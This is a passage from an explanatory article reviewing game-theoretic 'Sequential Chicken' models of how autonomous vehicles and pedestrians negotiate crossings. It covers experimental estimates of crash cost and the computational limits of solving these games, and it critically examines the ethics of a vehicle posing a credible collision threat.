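Researchers who describe traffic in the aggregate can leave this open and treat any equilibrium as a possible description of the data. A controller has to pick one. Fox and colleagues stress that it has to do so in real time and with no history, since the vehicle and the pedestrian have usually never met. They propose a procedure called *meta-strategy convergence*, which Camara, Cosar and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous Game Theory Pedestrian Modelling Method for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe as follows:

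1. List the equilibria, and remove any that are dominated (worse than another) or asymmetric, where possible.
2. Mix the strategies from the remaining equilibria in equal proportions. The mixture is generally not an equilibrium itself.
3. Start from that mixture and run *fictitious play*, in which each player repeatedly chooses the best reply to the other's average behaviour so far, until it converges on a single equilibrium.

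This procedure is meant to let two rational players reach the same answer independently, without communicating. When the payoffs are symmetric, the first step leaves only the mixed equilibrium. It removes both "the vehicle goes first" and "the pedestrian goes first" because they are mirror images, and two identical strangers have no reason to prefer one over the other.

This is a reasonable answer for identical strangers, but a pedestrian and a car are easy to tell apart. Any shared custom that distinguishes them, such as "cars go first here" or "people go first here", selects a pure equilibrium and removes the crashes. Camara, Cosar and their co-authors note that Millard-Ball's version of Chicken relies on local social norms, which they consider a weakness because drivers would need to know them. Human drivers mostly do, though, and a company could program them into its vehicles. Where no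 custom exists, or the two parties have different ones in mind, the mixed equilibrium is more plausible.

The model also needs ties to be common. Soni and Fox point out that if the squares were very small and the players knew each other's positions perfectly, one player would always be slightly closer and no game would ever take place. They suggest that real players are uncertain about positions, and that the size of the squares may represent this uncertainty. If so, a modeller can't simply shrink the squares to approximate continuous motion, because that would also change how often the players conflict.

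### When one player is stronger

A collision is far worse for the pedestrian than for the vehicle. In both accounts of the unequal version of the game, the stronger player wins more often, but for different reasons. Camara and Fox say the weaker player yields with higher probability, whereas Soni and Fox say the stronger player yields less and the pedestrian's probability of yielding stays the same.

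Neither matches the mixed equilibrium of one-shot Chicken, where a higher crash cost for the pedestrian makes the *vehicle* more cautious.

The selection procedure may explain the reversal. With unequal payoffs, none of the three equilibria is symmetric, so presumably none can be preferred for its symmetry and fictitious play has to start from a mixture of all three. If a crash in the one-shot payoff table counts as a loss of 100 seconds for the vehicle and 1,000 for the pedestrian, each player at first expects the other to go FAST about a third of the time, and both choose SLOW. As they keep choosing SLOW, each expects FAST less often. The vehicle gains by going FAST once it expects the pedestrian to do so less than 3% of the time, but the pedestrian's threshold is 0.3%. The vehicle therefore reaches its threshold first and starts going FAST, and from then on the pedestrian's best reply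 is to wait.

In this small example the stronger player always wins, whereas the published accounts describe a shift in probabilities, so this can only be part of the explanation. Still, the example means that the vehicle's advantage depends on how the players settle on an equilibrium, and a different procedure for choosing one could remove that advantage.

Camara and Fox conclude that if heavier vehicles win more encounters, buying a large SUV is rational for someone whose time is valuable, until other people do the same. They suggest taxes or other penalties to discourage this arms race.

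### The credible threat

Fox and colleagues mainly claim that when position is the only signal, optimal behaviour for both players must include some probability of letting a collision happen. A vehicle that always yields gives pedestrians no reason to yield, so it must sometimes carry on, even at short distances. Pedestrians also sometimes carry on, and occasionally both do so until they crash.

This is too strong as a statement about every equilibrium, since the pure equilibria contain no crashes. But an equilibrium in which the vehicle always goes first still relies on a threat. The pedestrian waits because she believes the vehicle would not yield if she stepped out, and as long as she believes this, the threat is never carried out.

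There is some evidence that people exploit vehicles that pose no such threat. In trials of automated minibuses in European cities, the minibuses stopped whenever a pedestrian stepped in front of them. Camara and colleagues report that after a few days some pedestrians seemed to have learned this and began stepping out on purpose, about once every three hours. Some did it for fun, according to the earlier paper by Camara, Romano and their co-authors. Interruptions at that rate are a nuisance for passengers, but they don't come close to preventing the vehicle from making progress. More people might do it if such vehicles were common, or the novelty might wear off.

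A vehicle with good brakes also probably can't make the threat believable. At 2 squares in Sequential Chicken, a crash is unavoidable because nobody can stop. A real car often can, and its passengers would much rather stop than hit someone. If both players still had to choose at the same moment, adding the option to stop wouldn't remove the risk, because both could still choose to go. But if the car can see the pedestrian step out and brake in time, she has effectively moved first, and the situation is Michieli and Badia's entry game, in which threatening to keep going doesn't deter her. To restore the threat, the designers would have to commit the car to not braking in some cases when it could.

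This is the main safety objection, and the model's developers accept it. Camara and Fox write that if hitting people is the vehicle's only way to penalize them, it must be programmed to provoke a crash occasionally, which they call undesirable and unethical. They add that the law might treat a death caused by a deliberate programming decision as premeditated. The objection still applies if the probability of a crash is very small. At one crash per million encounters, a fleet with ten million encounters a year would cause about ten crashes a year that its designers had chosen to allow.

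British law reformers have considered a milder form of the question. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission asked in a joint consultation whether automated vehicles should ever be allowed to edge through pedestrians, according to TransportXtra's *Law review for automated vehicles* (2018). Camara and Fox say the Law Commission also considered Sequential Chicken in its work on automated vehicles.

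### Replacing the collision with something milder

The equations allow penalties other than a collision. A pedestrian who would lose 2 seconds by waiting will wait if the probability of a penalty, multiplied by the time loss it is equivalent to, is more than 2 seconds. If the penalty is as bad as losing 100 seconds, a probability above 2% is enough. If it is as bad as losing 4 seconds, the vehicle would have to impose it more than half the time. The vehicle's designers can therefore use a milder penalty if the vehicle imposes it more often, but one as bad as losing 2 seconds or less wouldn't deter her even if it were certain.

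The proposals include sounding the horn and spraying water at people who block the vehicle. Camara and Fox prefer to use personal space, drawing on the anthropologist Edward Hall, who divided the space around a person into zones, including an intimate zone up to 0.45 metres away and a personal zone from there to 1.2 metres. A vehicle that comes this close makes most people uncomfortable without touching them. Camara (2022), in *Inferring and operating pedestrian behaviour models on autonomous vehicles*, calls this a "more friendly" solution than threatening a crash.

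Personal space fits the model easily because the crash squares mark a region around the conflict point, and Soni and Fox allow U_crash to cover either physical contact or an invasion of personal space there. They acknowledge that a single number may conflate two very different events, and suggest that future models use small penalties for coming close and a much larger one for contact.

The separation matters for safety because the two events are physically close together. A car that passes a metre from a pedestrian to make her uncomfortable could hit her if she stumbles or if its estimate of her position is off. Part of the discomfort presumably comes from the fear of being hit, so it could fade once people learn that these vehicles never hit anyone. A horn or a jet of water doesn't reduce the safety margin.

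It is unclear whether even these smaller penalties would be legal. Camara and Fox compare them to a Facebook experiment, widely criticised in 2014, that showed some users negative news stories without their consent to see whether it made them sad. A vehicle would also have to decide whom to penalise. In a model that uses only positions and speeds, someone who walks slowly because of age or disability can look much like someone who is blocking the road on purpose.

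## What people did when they played Sequential Chicken

The equations of Sequential Chicken don't set the value of U_crash, the delay a player would accept to avoid a collision, but this value determines how early players yield and how often they crash. Fanta Camara, Charles Fox and their co-authors have tried to estimate it from people's behavior, first with a board game and most recently with a real vehicle.

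### The board game, and how to fit a crash cost

In 2018 Camara and colleagues had 16 people play in pairs on a board with two crossing rows of squares. Both players started 10 squares from the intersection. On each turn, each player secretly picked a card marked 1 or 2, then both showed their cards together and moved that many squares. For the first three games, the experimenters asked them to avoid a collision and get across first, as if commuting to the office. For another three, whoever crossed first won two chocolates and the other player won one, but neither won any if they collided.

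To fit the model, the researchers try many pairs of values for the penalty for a crash and the penalty for losing one turn. For each pair, they solve the game to get the probabilities of SLOW and FAST in every state. Then they multiply together the probabilities of all the moves the players made. The product is the *likelihood*, and the best pair is the one with the largest likelihood.

Suppose two players are tied at 11 squares. If a crash is as bad as losing 100 turns, the equations in the worked example above give a 50% chance of SLOW. If it is as bad as losing 3 turns, they give 10%. So choosing SLOW here is evidence for the 100-turn value over the 3-turn value, and choosing FAST is evidence for the reverse.

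People do make moves that the theory gives probability zero, and a single such move would make the whole product zero. The researchers therefore assume that with probability s a player chooses at random. If the theory gives a move probability P, the fit uses (1 − s)P + s/2. With s = 0.1, a move with P = 0 is treated as 5% likely.

They can solve the game for only a limited number of pairs of values, so they use a *Gaussian process* to estimate the rest. This statistical method draws a smooth surface through known points, assuming that similar inputs give similar outputs, and estimates its own error between them. Here the inputs are the two costs and the height of the surface is the logarithm of the likelihood, so the highest point is the best fit. Only the ratio of the costs matters, because doubling both changes nobody's best move, so the surface should have a ridge rather than a single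 peak.

The error bands around the surface show how accurately the method has filled it in. How precisely the data determine the crash cost depends instead on how steeply the surface falls away from its peak. The papers in this series nevertheless cite the narrow error bands as a sign that their results are significant.

For the board game, the best fit was a cost of about 0 for a crash and 30 for a lost turn. Taken literally, this means the players did not mind crashing. Camara and colleagues suggest that a board game makes people think about winning, and they present the experiment mainly as a demonstration of the method. There were more collisions when chocolate was at stake. A player who crashed got only one chocolate fewer than one who came second, so it was worth taking risks to come first.

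### Walking on squares, then walking freely

In *Towards pedestrian-AV interaction*, Camara, Cosar and colleagues had eighteen staff and students from a computer science department play the game on a floor grid of 0.4-metre squares. They again played in pairs, with five games per pair. Players still chose cards, but now they walked the squares themselves, taking a turn about every 2 seconds while a laser scanner (lidar) tracked them. The model fitted best with a penalty of 30 for a crash and 45 for a lost turn, so a collision was as bad as losing two-thirds of a turn, or about 1.3 seconds. The fitted value of s was 11%.

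The researchers had not expected people to care so little about colliding. They offer three reasons: the laboratory was obviously safe, some players may have treated the game as a race, and bumping into another participant is less unpleasant than bumping into a stranger or a vehicle.

Camara and colleagues (2020) next let people walk naturally. They started each pair 6 metres from the intersection, said "go" and recorded them with lidar. Each of the nine pairs met five times, but the tracking lost people or picked up false targets so often that only 14 encounters, from six pairs, were usable.

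A model with squares and turns can't be fitted directly to a continuous walk, so the researchers cut the walk up afterwards:

1. Divide time into turns of 0.09 seconds and average each person's position over the turn.
2. Round that position to a square about 0.1 metres long.
3. Record the move as FAST if the person was walking faster than 1 metre per second, and as SLOW otherwise.

The best-fitting values were 220 for a crash and 465 for a lost turn, a ratio of about a half. Camara and colleagues note that this resembles the earlier results. In seconds, it is far lower than in those results because each turn lasted only 0.09 seconds, so about half a turn is roughly 0.04 seconds.

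A SLOW move loses half a turn, so slowing down to avoid a crash is never worthwhile if the crash penalty is less than half a turn. The natural-walking ratio is 0.47, just under that limit. On the accounting used in the worked example, the best-fitting players therefore always go FAST, and every SLOW counts as an error in the fit. Much the same holds for the floor grid. From 10 squares, letting the other player pass loses a full turn, which is more than the crash penalty of two-thirds of a turn, so both players should go FAST until they collide.

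People don't normally cross a room like that. The 1 metre per second threshold may be part of the reason. Someone who slows from 1.4 to 1.1 metres per second to let another person through has yielded, but still counts as FAST throughout. The researchers read the 11% error rate as a sign that the model describes people well, but it is weaker evidence if the fitted model amounts to a rule of never slowing down.

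### Virtual reality

Camara, Dickinson and colleagues (2019), in *Towards game theoretic AV controllers*, asked 11 people to cross a virtual road as they would in everyday life. The participants wore headsets, so a car could hit them without hurting them. The car approached from 40 metres away, played Sequential Chicken against them and updated its choice every 0.02 seconds. It drove at 30 km/h when it chose FAST and 15 km/h when it chose SLOW, and it never stopped.

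People were cautious. They crossed before the car in only 9 of 55 encounters, and usually slowed down soon after seeing it. The fitted penalty was 60 for a crash and 8 for a lost turn, so a crash was as bad as losing 7.5 turns. Camara, Dickinson and colleagues (2020) report the same result in *Examining Pedestrian-Autonomous Vehicle Interactions in Virtual Reality*.

In a longer paper, Camara and colleagues (2021) describe what appears to be the same experiment, but they count 6 crossings instead of 9 and fit a penalty of 330 for a crash and 0 for lost time. In two further experiments, nine people met the same car on the same road and six met a smaller vehicle on a park path. The fitted penalties were again 330 and 0 in both, with s at 32% on the road and 21% in the park.

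| Experiment | People in the analysis | Crash cost in turns | Length of a turn | Crash cost in seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Board game | 16 | about 0 | none | about 0 |
| Floor grid | 18 | 0.67 | about 2 s | 1.3 |
| Natural walking | 12 | 0.47 | 0.09 s | 0.04 |
| Virtual reality, 2019 fit | 11 | 7.5 | 0.02 s | 0.15 |
| Virtual reality, 2021 fits | 11, 9 and 6 | no limit | 0.02 s | no limit |

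The researchers conclude that virtual reality makes people behave more realistically, since they now care more about crashes than about time. People mostly waited for the car, which supports this conclusion, but the 2019 number doesn't support it because it compares a crash with a turn of only a fiftieth of a second. Measured in seconds, the crash penalty was lower than on the floor grid.

The 2021 paper reports that people valued avoiding a crash 330 times as much as saving time, but its estimates were 330 for avoiding a crash and 0 for saving time, which don't give a ratio of 330. If saving time has no value, a player minimises only the probability of crashing, and the best strategy is the same whether avoiding a crash is valued at 1 or 1,000. Camara and colleagues acknowledge that their data may not distinguish 330 from infinity and hope that a larger sample will. A larger sample could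 show whether people placed no value on time, but if they didn't, no amount of data could determine how much they valued avoiding a crash.

The fitted costs were also identical for the road and the park, so they did not reflect a large change in behaviour. People crossed first in 9% of encounters on the road and 34% in the park, where the vehicle slowed to 4 km/h instead of 15. The researchers reasonably attribute this difference to the lower speed, yet the paper cites the identical costs as evidence that people behaved similarly in both settings.

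Those two experiments also varied how finely the car divided space and how often it made a decision, to find the driving style that people found most natural. Participants sometimes rejected settings they had approved several times before. Some found it unnatural when the car slowed down and then kept driving, which is how a vehicle in Sequential Chicken yields.

### A real vehicle at a fifth of a metre per second

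Soni and Fox ran the first test with a physical automated vehicle. They used OpenPodcar2, a converted mobility scooter with a hard canopy that can carry one passenger. Soni, Waltham and colleagues (2026) describe its design in *OpenPodcar2* and say that participants in the earlier laboratory studies did not consistently behave realistically.

OpenPodcar2 can reach 15 km/h, but for this experiment its firmware limited it to 0.2 metres per second, or 0.7 km/h. To slow the pedestrians by a similar factor, Soni and Fox told them to walk in small steps and put one foot in every floor tile, which brought them down to about 0.4 metres per second. The vehicle's route planner ignored pedestrians so that it wouldn't steer around them. That also disabled its usual protection against hitting them, so throughout the drive a passenger held down a switch that cut the motor's power when released.

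Each of the 27 participants had to make 20 crossings. The instructions said that the vehicle would behave like a human driver, sometimes letting them pass and sometimes trying to pass first. If the passenger had to stop the vehicle for safety, the participant would count as "dead" and the crossing as failed. Soni and Fox fixed the number of crossings rather than the time so that people who hurried could go home sooner.

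The researchers discarded the first 2 metres of each walk, when people were still getting up to speed, which left 572 decision points with a real conflict. The pedestrian slowed immediately at 150 of them (26%). The pedestrian eventually went first in 57% and the vehicle in 43%. This split is weak evidence of who is more assertive, because the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point closer whenever the pedestrian won and further back whenever the pedestrian lost. These adjustments produced plenty of close contests, as intended, but they also pushed the result towards an even split.

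The best-fitting crash penalty was 3 seconds. The worked example's equations show why such a low value fits best. At full speed, both sides covered about two squares a second, so a turn lasts about a second. The paper gives the length of the pedestrian's squares as 0.2 metres in one place and 0.5 metres in another. The table uses 0.2 metres, which matches the walking speed.

| Distance to the conflict point | Chance of SLOW if a crash costs 3 s | Chance of SLOW if a crash costs 100 s |
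| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.8 m | 2% | 10% |
| 3.0 m | 4% | 27% |
| 2.2 m | 10% | 50% |
| 1.4 m | 26% | 59% |
| 0.6 m | 42% | 50% |

In the model, players who strongly want to avoid a crash start yielding several metres away. The participants mostly kept walking until they were much closer, so the model fits them better with a small crash penalty.

*Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* also gives a crash cost of around 3 seconds, for the earlier laboratory work, but the two figures probably don't confirm each other. The floor-grid result was a ratio of 30 to 45. Multiplying 30/45 by the turn length of about 2 seconds gives 1.3 seconds, while multiplying 45/30 by it gives 3 seconds.

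The vehicle's controller assumed a crash cost of 100 seconds. Soni and Fox say they based this on previous studies, though none of the fitted values in the first table is 100 seconds. They acknowledge that the mismatch was unavoidable because they could estimate the pedestrians' value only afterwards, but it makes the fitted value of 3 seconds harder to interpret. In the mixed equilibrium, a vehicle that assumes 100 seconds yields just often enough to leave a pedestrian indifferent between slowing down and going FAST if she also values a crash at 100 seconds. If she values it at 3, her best reply is to go FAST at every tie. The participants slowed down a quarter of the time, so either they cared more about a crash than the fit suggests, or they hadn't worked out how the vehicle behaved, or they weren't playing an equilibrium.

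### Why so little?

Three seconds is far below the millions of seconds that Soni and Fox suggest for real traffic. The most obvious explanation is that this vehicle was nearly harmless. It moved a metre every five seconds, and the researchers designed the experiment so that contact was very unlikely to hurt anyone.

Participants also knew that the passenger could stop the vehicle. The passenger made three emergency stops, and all the participants involved said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the passenger and would otherwise have been less aggressive. This is the most direct evidence for any of the explanations, though it comes from only three incidents. A failed crossing may still have carried a penalty, because if participants had to repeat it, they lost a minute or two, far more than 3 seconds.

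The third explanation is *proxemic*: it concerns personal space. Since U_crash also covers coming too close, the 3 seconds may reflect discomfort instead of fear of injury. With the squares used here, both players incur U_crash when the pedestrian is within about 0.4 metres of the conflict point and the vehicle is within about 0.16 metres of it. People might plausibly accept a few seconds of delay to avoid being that close.

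Camara and Fox (2020), in *Space Invaders*, modelled how a pedestrian's discomfort near a car might depend on distance. In their model, a pedestrian compares the discomfort of crossing near the car, measured in seconds, with the delay from waiting for it. They tried several formulas on two public data sets, one with 58 encounters staged by actors and one filmed by drone at four intersections, and penalised those with more adjustable numbers. The best was a hyperbola, in which halving the distance doubles the discomfort. If passing a car at 1 metre were as bad as losing 1 second, passing it at 33 centimetres would be as bad as losing 3. A collision needs no separate term because it is the case where the distance reaches zero.

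Camara and Fox also propose a physical reason for the sizes of Edward Hall's zones. The *crash zone* is so close to the vehicle that it can't stop in time. The *escape zone* is far enough away that the pedestrian can get across before the vehicle arrives. In the *trust zone* between them, she can't get clear in time and depends on the vehicle to brake. For a vehicle moving at walking pace, the trust zone runs from 1.16 to 3.65 metres, close to the 1.2 and 3.6 metres at which Hall's personal and social zones end. The match depends on inputs such as road width. Camara and Fox assume a road 2 metres wide, and a 3-metre road would move the outer boundary to 4.65 metres.

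The proxemic explanation is plausible for the physical experiment, but nobody measured how uncomfortable the participants felt. It also can't explain the board game, where nobody came near anybody else and the fitted crash cost was even lower. Wanting to win, with little to lose, was evidently enough to produce a low value there. Running the vehicle faster, with the same squares and turns per metre, could separate the explanations. Fear of injury should grow with speed, while discomfort that depends only on distance would stay the same.

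### The last metre

The fitted model closely matches the participants' behaviour between 4 metres and 1 metre from the conflict point. Within 1 metre, it predicts that they yield about half the time, but they nearly always yielded.

Soni and Fox suggest that people may depart from the optimal strategy at close range, or may freeze in surprise when the vehicle gets too near. They also point out that players in the model can't stop, whereas a real pedestrian can stand still. In the model, a pedestrian at the edge of the vehicle's path may crash even if she chooses SLOW, so she gains nothing by choosing it every time.

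They regard the poor fit as unimportant in practice, because most people have yielded before they get this close. That is fair for predicting the outcome of a typical encounter. But nearly all of the model's crashes come from these last few squares, where both players are still refusing to yield. If real pedestrians almost always stop there, the model greatly overstates how often two stubborn players collide, and the argument that some risk of collision is unavoidable becomes much weaker. It would still be reckless to conclude that a vehicle can safely keep going, because these people were walking at 0.4 metres per second towards a vehicle that was barely moving, and could stop within a step.

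### A good fit with few rivals

The researchers also plot the probability that a pedestrian has yielded at least once by each distance, assuming the vehicle hasn't. This curve rises in an S shape from almost 0 at 4 metres to almost 1, and the model matches it well. However, a cumulative probability can only rise, so any model in which people yield rarely at first and more often later will produce a similar curve.

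Soni and Fox compared different penalties for a crash within Sequential Chicken, but did not test it against other models. They adjusted the size of the squares by hand, and judged the model's fit on the same 572 decisions they had fitted it to. They say a better model may exist, and have published the data so that others can look for one.

One simple possible explanation, which involves no game theory, is that people walk until they are about a metre from the vehicle's path, then stop if it is still coming. If people differ somewhat in where they stop, this rule also gives an S-shaped curve, and it predicts that nearly everyone yields in the last metre. Even always predicting FAST would get 74% of the decisions right.

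The good fit shows that Sequential Chicken can reproduce how the chance of yielding rises from 4 metres to 1 metre, using a single crash cost. The experiment couldn't test whether pedestrians were responding to the vehicle's strategy, because the controller used a crash cost of 100 seconds throughout. If some participants had met a vehicle that yielded more often and others one that yielded less, game theory would predict that the two groups learn to behave differently, whereas the one-metre rule predicts that both would stop in the same place.

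## Why a short list of speeds keeps the game solvable

Sequential Chicken allows two speeds, but a person crossing a road can also stroll, run, hesitate or stop. Fox and colleagues wanted later versions to include a continuous range of speeds and complete halts. They warned that a computer might be able to handle continuous speeds only by sampling them, and that halts would allow games that never end.

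### Finding an equilibrium

John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with a finite number of players and actions has at least one equilibrium, though it may be mixed. This covers the payoff table for each turn of Sequential Chicken, so every state that backward induction reaches has a solution. The guarantee does not extend to all games with continuous actions.

A computer also has to find the equilibrium. In a 2×2 table this takes five checks. Four test whether either player would switch away from a given cell, and the fifth looks for a mix that leaves both players indifferent. In larger tables, leaving aside special cases such as tied payoffs, both players randomise over the same number of actions in any equilibrium. A solver can so try every pair of equal-sized sets of actions, one set for each player, but a 13×13 table has about 10.4 million such pairs.

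Better algorithms usually find one equilibrium much faster, but a vehicle also has to choose among the equilibria, and there can be many. A 2×2 table normally has at most three equilibria, while a 13×13 table in which the players gain only by matching each other's action has 8,191. Soni and Fox avoid most of this problem by giving both players the same payoffs, which leaves exactly one mixed equilibrium.

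### A game that has to end

Sequential Chicken always ends because its players can't stop. Suppose instead that both have reached the edge of the conflict point, and each can GO or STOP. A crash is as bad as losing 100 turns, and letting the other player pass loses one turn. If both stop, they lose a turn and face the same decision again, so the value of the state, V, appears in its own equation. If each player goes with probability p, the two options are equally good when

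−100p = −p + (1 − p)(V − 1)

The expected payoff from going is also V, so V = −100p. Substituting this gives 100p² = 1, so p is 10%. Both players stop in 81% of turns, and about one encounter in 19 ends in a crash. There is no limit on how long the standoff can last. If there were no penalty for delay, the solution would be p = 0, and neither player would ever go.

A game with halts can still be solved, but the solver can no longer compute each state's value from later states alone. With more actions, an equation like this may also have several solutions.

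Another way to guarantee that the game ends is to set a time limit. In *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018) modelled two cars on a motorway with a game of ten half-second steps, which ends after 5 seconds whatever the cars do. At a crossing, such a limit could make waiting look too attractive near the end, because the model leaves out anything that happens after the limit, including a conflict the players haven't resolved.

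Fox and colleagues suggest that halts might even make encounters safer. Drivers at a busy motorway merge may all slow towards a stop, which makes a collision less likely and less severe. They still think some threat of collision would have to remain, as in the example above.

### How quickly the game grows

With two speeds each, the players have four possible pairs of moves per turn, so ten turns have 4¹⁰ possible histories, about a million. With 13 speeds each, they have 169 pairs per turn, and ten turns have 169¹⁰ possible histories, about 2×10²². A computer checking a billion histories a second would need about 600,000 years to check them all.

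In *Dynamic Game-Theoretical Decision-Making Framework for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction with Human Bounded Rationality*, Dang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) gave their simulated pedestrian thirteen speeds, from 0 to 1.2 metres per second in steps of 0.1. This short list leaves out running and even an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second.

Many histories lead to the same positions. A player who goes SLOW and then FAST ends up in the same square as one who goes FAST and then SLOW. After ten turns with two speeds, each player has moved between 10 and 20 squares, so the million histories lead to only 11 × 11 = 121 pairs of positions. If the past matters only because it determines the players' present positions, the solver needs one payoff table for each pair. With 100 squares per player, that makes 10,000 small tables.

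This saving depends on what the state must include. Players in Sequential Chicken can change speed instantly, but a real car's options depend on how fast it is already going. Adding each player's current speed to the state, with 13 levels each, gives 10,000 × 13 × 13 = 1.69 million tables, each of size 13×13. If the players can also steer, the state must include their sideways positions and headings. The counts below use 100 cells for sideways position and 36 headings, 10 degrees apart.

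| What the model tracks for each road user | States with two road users | States with three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position along the path | 10,000 | 1 million |
| Position and speed | 1.69 million | 2.2 billion |
| Position, speed, sideways position and heading | 2×10¹³ | 10²⁰ |

Solving the two-player game with steering would take about 250 days, even at a million tables a second. Storing one byte per state would take 22 terabytes.

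A third road user also makes each table harder to solve. If each road user has 13 actions, the table grows from 169 cells to 2,197. The equations for a mixed equilibrium are linear with two players but not with three, because each player's expected payoff then involves the product of the other two players' probabilities. Fisac and colleagues kept to pairs of vehicles because the computation grows exponentially with the number of vehicles.

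### Solving the game before the drive

A computer can work out the solution in advance, as Soni and Fox's vehicle does at start-up. The vehicle then only has to consult a table of probabilities once every half second, and for 10,000 states that table would take up less than 100 kilobytes.

Fisac and colleagues did this for a larger game by simplifying it first. The full state of their two cars has eight dimensions, and a grid with 20 values for each dimension would have about 26 billion states. They kept only the distance between the cars, their relative speed and the automated car's sideways position, on a grid of 101 × 17 × 43, or about 74,000 states. Another version added the other car's sideways position and used a coarser grid of 75 × 12 × 12 × 21, or about 227,000 states. The amount of work is the number of states times each car's number of actions times the number of steps. Parallel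 hardware speeds this up by updating all the states for one step at once.

The simplification affected which manoeuvres the planner could find. In the smaller version, the human driver always stayed in the left lane, and the automated car overtook on the right. In the larger version, the automated car first drove up behind her to get her to move over, and overtook on the right only if she didn't.

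Each table also works for only one kind of road and one set of payoffs. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that a vehicle would need solutions for many scenarios. To change its estimate of a pedestrian's crash cost during an encounter, a vehicle would need a table for each value it might switch to, or time to solve the game again.

Modellers can also shorten the list of manoeuvres without putting the road on a grid. *A taxonomy of strategic human interactions in traffic conflicts* (2021) describes each road user by seven quantities, including position, velocity, acceleration and heading, but groups the actions under two manoeuvres, wait and proceed. Waiting can include a complete stop. The program generates several trajectories for each manoeuvre, and vehicles follow smooth curves within their physical limits. This makes the motion more realistic, but the model still considers only the generated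 trajectories.

### What the squares get wrong

Sequential Chicken needs two crash squares because a FAST player could jump over one. In general, the crash zone has to be at least as long as the fastest move, or the program has to check for contact during the move. Dang and colleagues use steps of 0.8 seconds, in which a car at 10 metres per second travels 8 metres. Their simulated car is 5 metres long, so comparing positions only at the end of each step could miss a collision.

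The two crash squares also make the chance of yielding vary unevenly with distance. If a crash is as bad as losing 100 turns, the equations of the worked example give a 17% chance of SLOW from 17 squares, 11% from 16 and 27% from 15. The dip at 16 squares comes from the difference between odd and even distances, which has no equivalent on a street.

The size of the squares also changes the predicted crash risk. Suppose two players are each 3 metres from the conflict point, and delay is negligible compared with a crash. With half-metre squares, they are 6 squares away and the probability of a crash is 1 in 8. With 15-centimetre squares, they are 20 squares away and the probability is 1 in 6,765. Smaller squares give the players more turns in which to choose differently, and also make the crash area smaller.

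Counting delay doesn't remove this effect. Players who start far apart lose at most about one turn on average, so the crash risk they accept falls towards zero as turns get shorter. Fox and colleagues raise a similar possibility, in which each turn lasts half as long as the one before, giving the players endless chances to break the tie. They point out that people and computers can only decide so fast. That is fair, but the minimum crash risk then depends on how often the players can reconsider, so a modeller who picks a turn length for convenience partly determines that minimum.

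The model's FAST speed also doesn't match natural walking. With the square size and turn length that Camara and colleagues used, a FAST player moves 2 squares per turn, or about 2.2 metres per second, which is a jog. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second counts as FAST in the data but covers only about 1.3 squares per turn. The fitted crash penalty may reflect this mismatch as well as people's preferences.

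### Braking, stopping and swerving

*Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* argues that Sequential Chicken can approximate any speed between SLOW and FAST if its squares are small enough and its turns short enough. A player who alternates between the two speeds averages one and a half squares per turn. But no combination of them gives a speed below SLOW, so the car can't make an emergency stop. The model also has no braking distance. A real car braking at 2.5 m/s² needs 1.7 seconds and about 10 metres to slow from 30 to 15 km/h, but the model's car changes speed instantly, so at close range it can yield when a real one couldn't.

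Standing still is hard to fit into the model, even when the experimenters know about the problem. In the trial with a real vehicle, some pedestrians stopped and waited for it to pass, which the model would treat as repeated SLOW moves. Soni and Fox kept only one action from the last square each pedestrian reached, so that a long wait didn't count as repeated yielding. They also had to choose squares so that pedestrians rarely moved less than one square per turn. At least one participant left the straight path, which the model doesn't allow either.

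Turns of equal length add the assumption that both players decide at the same moments, so neither measurably changes behaviour before the other. Fox and colleagues considered having the players alternate, which would break the tie, but rejected this because it would hide the main problem from the start.

### Do the squares stand for what people can't see?

Soni and Fox suggest that the squares may stand for people's uncertainty about positions, because with tiny squares and perfect perception there would be no contests. But contests would disappear only if the crash squares shrank with the rest of the grid, and real road users have a fixed size. A car 5 metres long takes half a second to pass a point at 10 metres per second, and a pedestrian takes 1.4 seconds to cross the car's 2-metre-wide path. If neither gives way, they collide whenever the front of the car arrives between half a second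 before she steps into its path and 1.4 seconds after, so being a centimetre closer doesn't settle who goes first. A finer model with a crash zone of realistic size would still have conflicts, but solving it would mean resolving many near-ties as well as exact ones.

Uncertainty surely matters, but squares represent it poorly. Two positions a centimetre apart can fall in different squares, while two that are 19 centimetres apart can share a 20-centimetre square. With a shared grid, both players must also agree on whether there is a tie. In reality, a pedestrian might think she is ahead while the car's software calculates that the car is, and if each then expects the other to yield, neither does. A vehicle's sensors wouldn't normally have the same errors as a person's eyes, either.

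For practical reasons, Soni and Fox chose squares large enough to produce plenty of ties but small enough to show how yielding changed with distance. When fitting the model, they assumed that both players perceived their arrival times as equal. Researchers could test the perceptual explanation by measuring how accurately pedestrians judge arrival times, using that measurement to set the size of the squares, and checking whether the model still fits.

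### When a coarse model is good enough

Predicting who goes first needs much less detail than choosing how hard to brake. If the pedestrian will clear the road 3 seconds before the car arrives, an error of 20 centimetres in her position doesn't change who goes first. A modeller can check whether the squares are small enough by halving their size and solving the game again. If the same player still goes first in nearly every case, the coarse version is adequate for that question. It may still be useless for estimating the probability of a crash, which depends heavily on the size of the squares.

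Fisac and colleagues use a coarse game in this way and leave the details to a second planner, which uses a more realistic model of the car but plans only half a second ahead, in steps of 0.1 seconds. This planner scores each possible path partly by the value the coarse game gives to the state where the path ends. In a simulated overtaking manoeuvre, the car using the short-range planner alone accelerated, then braked and stayed behind the other car. With the coarse game's values added, it overtook. Extending the short-range planner to 2 seconds and starting its search from several different paths didn't help, and made it too slow for real-time use.

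These simulations had two cars on a straight motorway, and a computer program simulated the human driver. A pedestrian can stop or turn within a step, so the coarse game might miss more of what matters at a crossing.

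## What goes wrong when speed and steering are continuous

A driver can brake slightly harder at any moment, and a pedestrian can speed up by a few centimetres per second. A *differential game* models this motion directly, without dividing space into squares or time into turns. This avoids the artefacts of the grid, but a usable equilibrium is no longer guaranteed to exist.

### The continuous problem

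Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games*, describe the motion of N players with one equation:

x′ = f(t, x, u₁, …, u_N)

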